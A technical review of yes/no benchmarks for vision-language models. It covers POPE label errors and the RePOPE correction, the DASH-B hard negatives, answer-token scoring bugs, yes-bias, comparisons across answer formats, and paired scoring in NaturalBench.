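Neuhaus and Hein re-annotated all 500 POPE images. Two people agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or a matter of definition. Of the original yes answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the original no answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The wrong yes answers usually involved a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle" or parsley labelled "broccoli". The wrong no answers involved things the original annotators had overlooked, such as people in the background. One ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

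These errors limit what a POPE score can show. A model that agreed with Neuhaus and Hein on every clear case would score between 85.5% and 94.5% on the original labels, depending on its answers to the ambiguous questions. The most accurate of the 17 models they tested scored 90.5%, so a model that made no clear mistakes could have scored lower than that.

POPE counted some models' mistakes as correct. InternVL2.5-26B said yes to 1,402 of the 1,500 objects that POPE lists as present, but at most about 1,360 of those 1,500 are clearly or arguably in the pictures. At least about 40 of its yes answers were therefore about objects that Neuhaus and Hein judged absent. Annotators and models may make the same mistake when two objects look alike, such as a scooter and a motorcycle.

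Neuhaus and Hein made a corrected version, RePOPE, by fixing the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous questions. The models' rankings by precision and by recall stayed much the same, but their ranking by F1, POPE's main measure, changed a great deal. The table gives the average over the three variants for five of the models.

| Model | Share of yes answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
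|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

The models that rose after the labels were corrected say yes less often. The original labels marked some absent objects as present, which lowered these models' recall when they correctly answered no. The models that fell had answered yes for many of those objects. On the random variant, correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false yeses for most models, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B.

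*Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the RePOPE labels for its MSCOCO questions. But correct labels do little to make the test harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still get more than 90% of both the yes and the no questions right.

### A harder set of absent objects

DASH-B keeps POPE's type of question and replaces its easy negatives. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) write in *DASH* that they built it because POPE no longer separated models well and its labels were unreliable. They checked 137 answers that POPE counted as false yeses by one model, PaliGemma. The object was present in the image in 25.5% of these cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. POPE also covers only 80 kinds of object, so it can miss mistakes that occur with others.

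Augustin and colleagues searched for photographs that lead a model to report an absent object. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In one version of the method, the researchers searched ReLAION-5B, a web-scale image collection, for photographs matching these descriptions. In the other, they used an image generator to turn each description into a picture in which the model reported the object but an object detector did not find it, then searched for similar real photographs. They kept a photograph if the model answered yes and the detector was confident that the object was absent, then looked for more like it to check that the error was systematic.

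Across three models, the search produced more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some of the associations are easy to guess, such as sheet music and a cello, but others are strange, such as one model that falsely detected dams in cartoon frogs.

For DASH-B, Augustin and colleagues took images that misled two further models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each image, which left 1,341 images covering 70 objects. They then added an equal number of images that do contain the objects. On questions whose correct answer is no, three open models not used in the selection averaged 96.0% accuracy on POPE but only 48.6% on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini answered 76.7% of these DASH-B questions correctly.

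The drop shows that high scores on POPE don't carry over to harder photographs. Augustin and colleagues chose the images because they had fooled other models, so the drop doesn't measure how often models invent objects in ordinary use. DASH-B also tests only recognition, and a model that sees every object correctly would get full marks without counting, ordering or linking anything.

### Which tokens count as yes

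POPE scores also depend on how the marking program reads an answer, as Jayakumar and Thilak found while trying to reproduce published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model. The marking rule they examined compares the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. A model's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and the rule uses the lowercase versions without a space. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered all 9,000 questions with the capitalised versions that start with a space, so the rule compared two tokens that the model never produced.

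Jayakumar and Thilak then marked the same answers with a rule that covers all eight versions.

| POPE variant | F1, two tokens | F1, eight tokens | Yes answers, two tokens | Yes answers, eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.0% | 87.1% | 64.4% | 41.1% |
| Popular | 79.6% | 85.0% | 70.7% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial | 76.1% | 82.2% | 76.0% | 45.2% |

The two-token rule recorded many noes as yeses but never a yes as a no. On the adversarial variant, the model said no 1,644 times, and the rule recorded 924 of those answers as yes. As a result, 660 right answers were scored as wrong and 264 wrong answers as right. A tester using this rule would report a strong yes-bias in a model that says yes less than half the time. The rule also exaggerates how much harder the adversarial questions are than the random ones, since the gap in F1 is 7.9 points with two tokens and 4.9 with eight.

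Tests on four other models showed that a fixed list of tokens is unreliable. When Jayakumar and Thilak applied LLaVA-1.5's eight token numbers to Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which have different vocabularies, F1 fell to zero. When they looked up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary, the same models scored between 84.6% and 91.6%. Searching the written answer for "yes" or "no" gave identical results for most models but failed for InstructBLIP, because the text their program recovered did not begin with the answer. InstructBLIP's F1 was 66.7% on every variant instead of 82% to 88%, the same score as a model that always says yes.

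How much this affected published results is unknown. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers on reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and none states its rule for reading the answers. The papers' scores for the unmodified model on the adversarial variant range from 73.5% to 82.1%. Five of the six report improvements smaller than the 6.1-point difference that the reading rule alone produced. The baseline scores could also differ because of the instructions given to the model or numerical precision, and Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed version of the model. An improvement is still informative if the paper scored the model the same way before and after the change.

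### Yes-bias and its direction

In 2023, some models answered yes to almost every POPE question. More recent models favour one answer less strongly, and they do not all favour the same one. The 17 models in Neuhaus and Hein's audit answered yes to between 40.2% and 58.3% of questions. Twelve answered yes less than half the time, which looks like a tendency towards no.

Many of POPE's original yes labels were wrong or ambiguous, so only about 43% of the correct answers in RePOPE are yes. Measured against that share, 11 of the 17 models say yes too often and six too rarely. How often a model says yes also depends on the questions. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO said yes to 51.5% of the random questions and 64.8% of the adversarial ones. Both variants use the same questions whose correct answer is yes, so the whole increase comes from yes answers about absent objects.

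Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, found a clearer lean towards "yes" on NaturalBench, which pairs questions and images so that always giving the same answer fails. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all favoured "yes", even on questions whose right answer was "no". After training on 30,000 pairs of right and subtly wrong responses, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". The researchers attribute this to better perception and reasoning, but it could also be partly a change in how readily the models answer "yes", which would not require better perception.

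Wording can change the rate as well. Augustin and colleagues asked PaliGemma 11 versions of the presence question about photographs that had already misled it. It answered yes 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time to "Is OBJ in the image?", where OBJ is the object's name. This wording resembles the questions in its training data.

A model with a yes-bias might favour the word "yes", the option that comes first in the instruction, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. An ordinary yes/no question does not separate these causes. MME, for example, ends every question with "Please answer yes or no", so "yes" is always the first option.

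*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated a model's verdict from its bias toward a word and its bias toward a position, in a study without images. The study ran 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas with ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, and printed "yes" first in half the questions and "no" first in the others. A consistent model that says yes to one question should say no to its opposite. A model biased toward a word gives the same word to both, and a model biased toward a position changes its answer when the order changes. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to separate the word from the verdict. The results are on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias.

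When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without first writing out its reasoning, it had a bias of 0.91 towards "no". Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had no detectable preference for agreeing or disagreeing. For GPT-5.6-Luna, reversing the yes/no questions showed a bias of only 0.08, not distinguishable from zero, but with neutral labels the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A benchmark that balanced its questions and the order of its options would have missed this preference.

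All 23 model settings in the study had at least one detectable bias. More reasoning reduced some of these biases but did not reliably remove them. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for agreeing fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model's own ratings of the options were nearly tied, and they disappeared where its ratings clearly favored one option. If the same is true of questions about images, a benchmark of easy questions would make a biased model look unbiased.

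It is far from certain that this finding applies to questions about images. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, while the presence of a dog is usually a matter of fact, and a model that detects the dog reliably may not fall back on a habitual answer. Huang's intervals also rest on at most 18 dilemmas, however many times the models answered each one. The design would still be easy to apply to images. A tester could ask both "Is there a dog in the image?" and "Is the image free of dogs?", and vary the labels and their order.

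### Recent scores on POPE and MME

Recent POPE results for small open models mostly lie between 80% and the low 90s, and the newest models do not consistently lead. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) gives average accuracies of 90.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 87.9% for both Gemma3n and InternVL3, 84.5% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and 81.4% for LLaVA-1.5. In *SAVAA* (2026), which averages over three image collections, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 93.2% on the random variant and 88.5% on the popular one, while InternVL3.5-8B scores 91.0% and 82.9%. The popular questions still separate these two models by 5.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for the random ones.

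The same model can receive very different POPE scores in different papers. On the random variant, *NoLan* (2026) reports an F1 of 80.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while *Beyond the Vision Encoder* reports 93.9%. The gap between models also varies. Wadhawan and colleagues report POPE scores of 85.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a difference of 0.4 points, but LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are 9.5 points apart in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*. In Wadhawan and colleagues' results, the POPE scores barely reflected a large difference in counting and spatial relations, which CV-Bench tests and where LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.1%.

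None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still differ on POPE. A gap of a point or two would be hard to interpret, because label errors and marking rules can change scores by more than that.

MME is even less suited to comparing strong models. Hallucination studies often use only its four subtasks on common objects, which total 240 questions according to *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). Each subtask's score is the sum of accuracy and accuracy+, with a maximum of 200, and random guessing averages 75. With only 60 questions per subtask, a model with a true accuracy of 93% could easily outscore one with a true accuracy of 97%.

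## The same question asked in different answer formats

Yes/no and open-ended scores are hard to compare when the questions also differ in content, as object presence and counting questions do in TDIUC. Several research groups have avoided this problem by asking about the same content in two or more formats. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because the groups included different questions in their scores. In some comparisons, models score highest on yes/no questions, while in others they fail yes/no questions after answering the open-ended versions correctly.

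### Scores over all questions

*Dr.V* (2025), a benchmark of hallucination in models that answer questions about video, includes 1,000 questions that each appear in three forms: yes/no, four-option multiple choice, and a request for a caption. Accuracy was consistently highest on the yes/no form, lower on multiple choice and lowest on captions.

Guessing alone would produce this order, since the chance level falls from each format to the next. The order therefore doesn't show that the yes/no form makes the video easier to understand.

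Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in images with an earlier benchmark, ConBench, described in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked about the same content in prompts that allowed different numbers of possible answers. Among questions with a restricted set of answers, accuracy fell as the set grew. They also found that models contradicted themselves across formats, and that closed commercial models did so less than open ones. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to harder material. Its benchmark pairs each image with two logically equivalent questions, in categories that include complex counting and spatial reasoning, and checks whether the two answers agree.

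The gap between formats can also come from vocabulary. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), every model lost between 12.0 and 27.7 points when it had to name what was in a picture instead of choosing the name from a list. Many of the pictures show closely related species or crop varieties, some with abbreviated or coded names that a model is unlikely to produce without seeing them listed. A model might distinguish two varieties and still be unable to name either.

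### Choice and open-ended scores in commercial models

Few format comparisons include commercial models. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does, but it compares multiple-choice with open-ended questions and has no yes/no version. It tests whether models report what is in a picture when text or habit suggests something else. The first of its three levels gives the cleanest comparison because it asks a neutral question about pictures with unusual features, such as an unexpected colour or number of parts. The other two levels add a misleading statement, which the two formats use differently.

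At the first level, 11 of the 12 models, all but Gemma-3, scored 3 to 12 points higher on multiple choice. The last column of the table gives the multiple-choice score corrected for guessing, assuming each question had two options.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Multiple choice, corrected for two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.1% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5% | 68.5% | 55.0% |
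| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 66.2% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.0% | 56.6% | 7.9% |

The two-option assumption follows the paper's description of the task, in which the model picks between the visual fact and a common-sense alternative. Under this assumption, only Gemini-3-Flash still does better on multiple choice than on open-ended questions. If the questions had four options, GPT-5.1's corrected score would be 70%, about the same as its open-ended score. Both corrections subtract too much, because they assume that a model that misses the odd feature picks at random, when it will tend to choose the common-sense option.

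Writing out intermediate reasoning made little difference to the gap between formats. Averaged over all three levels, multiple-choice scores were 17.0 points higher than open-ended scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 17.4 points higher for the version of the same model that reasons before answering.

### Questions a model has already answered correctly

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, tested whether a model that answers an open-ended question correctly also answers it correctly in another format. They used GQA without its yes/no questions, and SeedBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the answer options removed. They put these open-ended questions to several open models and kept, for each model, only the ones it answered correctly.

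The language model GPT-5.1 then rewrote each of these questions as a yes/no question. For example, "What is the person near the garbage bin wearing?" could become "Is the person near the garbage bin wearing a coat?" When the right answer was meant to be no, Fan and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to propose something clearly wrong and avoid near misses. For GQA, GPT-5.1 also wrote a multiple-choice version with three wrong options that were easy to rule out, while SeedBench questions kept their original options. Fan and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent on a question if it got either the yes/no or the multiple-choice version wrong.

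Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM-4.1V were all inconsistent on more than 15% of the GQA questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate reached 38% on SeedBench, depending on the task. Inconsistency was highest on tasks that required locating several objects, such as spatial relations and counting. Yes/no scores are already hard to interpret on these tasks, and models often found the answer unaided but failed a version of the question with an easy wrong alternative.

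The inconsistency rate doesn't measure how often models fail yes/no questions, because a failure in either format can make the answers inconsistent. A rate of 15% could mean that a model failed about 8% of the questions in each format, if the failures were independent, or 15% in one format and none in the other.

Faulty rewriting explains some of the failures. Fan and colleagues had people check 500 rewritten questions, 100 for each type of conversion. For questions converted from open-ended ones, the checkers judged the answer correct in 96.5% of the yes/no versions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice versions. If no question had a fault in both versions, 8.7% had a fault in one. A model that understood the picture could lose credit on those, so bad questions might account for up to about half of a 15% failure rate, but not much of a 38% rate. On SeedBench only the yes/no version was new, and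 the checkers accepted 92.6% of the yes/no questions made from multiple-choice items.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even when the format stays the same. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) asked BLIP-2 an open-ended question about the purpose of something on a horse's legs. They worded it three ways and got three answers: to protect against splinters, to protect the legs, and to make the hooves more visible. Some of the inconsistency in *Tinted Frames* may also come from rewording. A set of reworded questions that stayed open-ended would have measured this effect.

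### What the selection leaves out

Fan and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in open-ended form, so their inconsistency rate can count only changes from right to wrong. It leaves out questions that the model answered wrongly in open-ended form but would have answered correctly in yes/no form. The rate therefore can't show whether the yes/no format lowers a model's overall score.

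Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 open-ended questions correctly. When the same questions are asked in yes/no form, it gets 15% of those 60 wrong, which leaves 51 right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 20 right. Its yes/no score is 71%, 11 points above its open-ended score, even though it missed nine questions that it had answered correctly in the open-ended format. Correcting 71% for guessing gives 42%, well below the open-ended 60%.

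The selection also includes some lucky guesses. A model that answers "white" when asked the colour of any plate will be right fairly often. If it then rejects white in the yes/no version, the experiment treats this as a loss of information that the model never got from the image. Open-ended guesses are rarely right when a question has many plausible answers, but many GQA questions have only a few, such as whether an umbrella is open or closed.

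*Tinted Frames* and *Dr.V* don't contradict each other. *Dr.V* compares scores on the whole set, including gains from guessing, while *Tinted Frames* measures how reliably a model keeps a right answer when the format changes. An experiment that reported all four combinations of right and wrong answers across two formats would show both effects.

### Attention under the three formats

Fan and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. When a model computes a new token, it mixes in information from earlier tokens, including those that represent the image, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes. Weights from a single layer say little about the final answer, because later layers mix the information again. Fan and colleagues therefore used a method called attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all the layers. For each layer they take

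A = ½W + ½I,

where W is the layer's table of attention weights and I, the identity matrix, stands for the information that passes through the layer unchanged. Multiplying these tables together, with adjustments that keep each row summing to one and allow for the position of each token, estimates how much of the output comes from each part of the image.

They asked 10,000 GQA questions and about 300 questions from V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, in all three formats. Both datasets mark the region that contains the object each question is about. On the GQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave that region 19% of its attention in the open-ended format, around 12% in the yes/no format and 13% in multiple choice. On V*, the share fell by roughly half. Attention to the image as a whole also fell, and a larger share of the remaining image attention went to background areas with little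 meaning.

The formats looked alike in the early layers and diverged from about layer 12, in the layers where information from the text and the image combines. Fan and colleagues also separately varied the question and the closing instruction, such as "Answer with Yes or No". Changing the question produced about three times as much variation in attention as changing the instruction, so dropping the instruction would probably not remove the effect.

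Four other model families showed a similar fall in attention to the relevant region. Gemma3 was a partial exception, because its attention to the image as a whole was sometimes higher under yes/no questions than under open-ended ones.

A model could attend less to an object without losing accuracy, since confirming that a chair is made of leather might take less information than naming the material. To test this, Fan and colleagues changed the attention weights while the model answered yes/no and multiple-choice questions. One version scaled up the weights of the whole image to their level for open-ended questions. The other kept the total fixed and moved weight towards the marked region. With the average GQA figures, 19% and 12%, the second version would multiply the region's weight by about 1.6.

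| Change to attention | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | +2.7 points | +1.6 points | about +0.2 points | about +0.2 points |
| More attention to the marked region | +2.0 points | +2.9 points | about +1.3 points | about +1.3 points |

The small gains suggest that some errors come from attending to the wrong part of the image. The 2.0-point gain on V* is only six of 300 questions, while the 1.3-point gain on GQA is more reliable because it is based on 10,000 questions. Fan and colleagues call the shift in attention the principal cause of the lower accuracy and the inconsistency, but these figures do not support so strong a claim. Steering attention towards the marked region also gives the model a hint it would not normally have, since the region comes from human annotations. The same hint might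 have improved open-ended answers.

A second experiment needed no marked regions at test time. Fan and colleagues trained eight additional input tokens for yes/no questions and eight for multiple choice, leaving the model unchanged. The training rewarded correct answers and attention that resembled the pattern for open-ended questions. With these tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency fell by 15% on SeedBench's counting questions. Its accuracy on V* rose from 67.0% to 69.5%, but fell to 65.7% with tokens trained only for correct answers.

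On POPE, scores rose by at most one point, and GLM-4.1V's score fell from 88.5% to 87.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.7 points on HallusionBench, another yes/no test. Even if attention explains part of the format effect, restoring it doesn't reliably improve scores on common yes/no benchmarks.

### Four yes/no judgements in place of one choice

*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) compares answer formats while testing whether models can classify plants, animals and objects at several levels. One of its datasets contains photographs of 200 bird species, each with an order, family, genus and species. In the main test, a model chooses among four names at each level. The three wrong names are those an image-matching program found most similar to the photograph.

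For the yes/no variant, they turned the four options into four statements, such as "The bird in the image belongs to the order Passeriformes", and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about each one separately. They counted the model as right only if it said yes to the true statement and to none of the others. They also tested the model without any options.

| Format | Species right | Average over the four levels | All four levels right |
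|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among four | 65.5% | 80.9% | 43.8% |
| Four yes/no judgements | 51.7% | 63.2% | 16.2% |
| Open-ended | 22.0% | – | 9.4% |

The yes/no version lowered the species score by 13.8 points. The scoring rule accounts for part of the drop, because it requires four correct judgements where the original question required one. If the judgements were independent and equally likely to be correct, a species score of 51.7% would correspond to about 85% accuracy per statement, since 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52. A benchmark that marked each statement separately could have reported a figure near 85% for the same answers. That figure would also overstate the model's ability, because three of the four statements are false and a model that always answers no would score 75%.

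The rule also lowers the score a model can get by guessing. A model that picks at random gets 25% on four-option questions. If it flips a coin for each statement instead, it says yes to only the true one about 6% of the time (1 in 16). Its best guessing strategy is to say yes at random a quarter of the time, which succeeds in 10.5% of cases. After correcting for guessing, the four-option score is 54% and the yes/no score is 46% to 48%, depending on how the model guesses. The correction removes more than a third of the original gap.

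The rest may come from losing the comparison between options, which is how Tan and colleagues explain the fall. A model choosing among four options needs only to find the name that fits best, but a model judging separate statements also needs a threshold for saying yes. Suppose a model scores the fit of four similar gulls to a photograph as 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, with the highest score for the right gull. It would pick that gull from a list, but with a threshold of 0.6 it would say yes twice and fail. It passes only if the threshold falls between the two highest scores, and a single threshold is unlikely to do so for every bird. A strong yes-bias would lower scores much more here than in a format with one yes question and one no question.

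The drop in the last column is much larger, at 27.5 points, mostly because a model must get all four levels right. If it gets each level right 80.9% of the time and the levels are independent, it gets all four right about 43% of the time (0.809⁴). At 63.2% per level, that falls to 16%. Both are close to the measured figures, so the yes/no format seems to have made each level harder without changing the correlation between errors at different levels.

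The open-ended score is the lowest, but as with the crop varieties, the model has to produce an exact name. The choice of wrong options mattered more than the change to yes/no. When Tan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random, the model's species score on the four-option questions rose from 65.5% to 97.2%. The yes/no test would presumably also have been much easier if its false statements had named random birds.

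### Scores without the picture

Changing the answer format can raise a model's score without any contribution from the image. In October 2026, researchers testing how models reason about 3D objects showed twelve open models pictures of objects built from 10 to 15 cubes and asked how many cubes each contained. When they asked the same question with five options, the models scored 39.0 points higher on average, and one gained 57.8 points.

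The researchers had always put the right number third, as a deliberate control. To check whether the models needed the pictures, they asked three models the same questions without them. Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%. In the same benchmark's other multiple-choice tasks, where the position of the right answer varied, always choosing the same position would score between 37% and 51%.

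Giving the same answer every time also scored points on open-ended and binary questions. Without images, all three models answered "3" to every question about how many floors of an object were visible, and were right 43% of the time. On a binary task, all three gave the same answer throughout and scored 51%. Chance accuracy on an open-ended count is close to zero only if the correct numbers are spread widely, and in this test they were not. Running a model without images is a simple check on either format and gives the baseline a score should beat.

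### Do the formats rank models the same way?

A benchmark could inflate every score and still put models in the right order. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* tested this for multiple choice on three datasets with seven open models, among them LLaVA-1.5, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers removed the options, had the models write short answers, and used a language model to mark them. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is

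(pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general and outside knowledge) | 0.09 | about 11 |
| HRBench-4K (large pictures) | 0.52 | about 16 |
| V* (small details in large pictures) | 0.67 | about 17 or 18 |

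On A-OKVQA, which of two models did better on multiple-choice questions barely predicted which did better on open-ended ones. These figures are imprecise because they come from only seven models. If the two formats were unrelated, τ would still vary between sets of seven models with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so even a τ of 0.52 could arise by chance.

Multiple-choice rankings are also unstable. The same study tested 48 combinations of option label, punctuation after the label and separator between options, changing nothing else. On A-OKVQA, the choice of format changed LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by almost 50 points and moved it from second-lowest to first. One cause was that some models' vocabularies merge a bracket and a letter into a single token, so the bare letter "A" that the model should answer with never appears in its input. A weak correlation between multiple-choice and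 open-ended scores may therefore partly reflect trouble with option labels, which yes/no questions don't have. It would be wrong to apply the value of τ to yes/no benchmarks.

The marking of the open-ended answers adds uncertainty too. The researchers did not systematically check the language model that judged them, and it belongs to the same family as some of the models it judged.

### When the yes/no format helps and when it hurts

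Whether a yes/no format raises or lowers a model's score depends on how the tester scores the answers. It raises the score when the measure is plain accuracy over all questions, because correct guesses count. The advantage grows when the false statements are far from the truth or when the open-ended answer is a specialised name. Most yes/no benchmarks report plain accuracy, so leaderboard readers are more likely to overestimate a model than to underestimate it.

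Yes/no questions lower a model's score when credit depends on several answers agreeing, as in the bird test, or when the score includes only questions that the model could already answer. *Tinted Frames* gives some reason to think that yes/no questions can hide counting and spatial abilities that open-ended questions would reveal. A wrong yes/no answer about a count is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot count the objects, especially if the model says yes too readily or too rarely.

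These findings about yes/no questions come mostly from small open models. The five model families in *Tinted Frames* have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues tried the yes/no variant on one 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash appear only in the comparison of multiple choice with open-ended questions, where both scored higher with options before any correction for guessing. It is not known whether the strongest commercial models of late 2026 get questions wrong in yes/no form that they answer correctly in other formats. Researchers could test this with the *Tinted Frames* procedure, which doesn't require access to a model's internals.

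## Yes/no tests built to require reasoning

The yes/no format does not limit what a question can demand. Most of the weaknesses described so far come from the questions people tend to write, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and from the way testers score the answers. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark HOB-VL uses certificate size, argue from logic that the words "and", "or" and "not" can express any function of a finite list of true-or-false facts. Ten facts can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A yes/no question can make yes the right answer for any selection of those combinations, so ten facts allow 2¹⁰²⁴ conditions that differ in meaning.

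A yes/no question can also require counting and multi-hop inference, as in "Are there more ducks on the pond than legs on the animal beside the bench?" The answer is still one word. If the facts in the picture have been recorded, a program can compute the correct answer, however complicated the question.

### From coloured shapes to logical connectives

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced SHAPES because many questions in the photograph datasets of the time needed little reasoning. SHAPES consists of 244 yes/no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The paper's system assembles a small network for each question out of reusable parts. For this one, two parts locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts the focus from the circles to the area above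 them, a fourth finds where that area overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether anything is left. The system beat competing methods on SHAPES by as much as 25 points. On a large photograph dataset, its results were comparable to or better than theirs, so the shape questions distinguished the methods more clearly than the photograph questions did.

SHAPES pairs every question with each of its 64 pictures. This removes any link between the kind of picture and the kind of question, but it does not make yes and no equally common. Kafle and Kanan therefore overstate the effect of the pairing in *Visual Question Answering* when they call SHAPES completely balanced. One of their own examples asks whether a blue shape is red, and the answer is no for every picture if each shape has one colour.

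NLVR, from 2017, replaced generated questions with sentences that people wrote about synthetic images, and a system had to label each sentence true or false. According to *lilGym* (2022), which reuses the data, the sentences involve spatial relations, quantities and sets. NLVR's successor, NLVR2, uses real photographs. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, collected 107,292 examples, each a sentence with a pair of photographs. One sentence begins "The left image contains twice the number of dogs as the right image" and also requires at least two standing dogs across the pair. A system has to count the dogs in each photograph, compare the counts and then count the standing dogs.

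To collect the sentences in NLVR2, Suhr and colleagues showed each writer four pairs of similar photographs. The writer chose two pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of those and false of the others. Each sentence therefore appears with both labels, so its wording alone does not give away the answer. A second check removed the 8.5% of examples on which the new label disagreed with the writer's. Methods that had done well on earlier reasoning datasets scored poorly on NLVR2. However, not every sentence requires several steps of reasoning. Suhr and colleagues told writers to avoid simple object identification, but they acknowledge that writers could sometimes just name an object that happened to appear only in the chosen pairs.

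*VQA-LOL* (2020) tested logic more directly by joining ordinary questions with "and", "or" and "not". For the park photograph, it might ask "Is there a dog, and is the cat not black?" Leading models of the time could answer two questions correctly and still fail on their combination. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for inconsistent answers. The penalty is named after Fréchet, whose inequalities limit how probable a combination can be. If a model gives one statement a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, the probability that both are true has to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. The new model handled combined questions much better and kept its accuracy on ordinary ones. Neural networks could therefore learn to answer such questions, but ordinary training had not taught the earlier models to combine their answers.

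### How paired scoring works

Making a question's condition more complicated doesn't prevent lucky guesses, but paired scoring, which MME's accuracy+ uses, greatly reduces their effect. A model gets credit only if it answers every question in a linked set correctly, so random guessing on k questions succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 25% for a pair and about 6% for a set of four. If the correct answers within a set differ, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

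Whether the score also rules out answering without the picture depends on what the questions in a set share. MME asks two different questions about one picture, so a system that never sees the picture may still pass. *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that in MME the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is yes 97.5% of the time, while the answer to the same question about furniture is always no. A system that has learned this pattern can usually get both questions right without looking. Asking the same question about two pictures with opposite answers, as in the balanced cartoon scenes, prevents this.

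A third design groups questions that have the same correct answer, such as two wordings of the same condition. It exposes contradictions, but a model that always gives the same answer passes half the sets on a balanced test.

A small error rate also causes a large drop in paired scores, much as it does in scores for whole orders. Label errors do just as much harm, since if 2% of labels are wrong, up to 8% of the sets of four can contain a wrong label.

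### NaturalBench

NaturalBench uses sets of two images and two questions, arranged so that the right answer changes whenever either the image or the question changes. A model that ignores the images or the questions cannot pass a set. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs for which two earlier image-matching models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had mixed up the captions. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions that should have opposite answers for the two photographs, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" The researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on its answers. The English part has 5,800 yes/no items and 1,800 multiple-choice items, and the published scores combine them.

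As a check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions and answers, without images. It did no better than chance on the other half, although the same procedure had produced scores well above chance on older benchmarks, including MME.

The table compares single answers with whole sets. The last column is the fourth power of the first, which is the share of sets a model would pass if its errors were independent.

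| | Single questions | Same question, both images | All four right | All four, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
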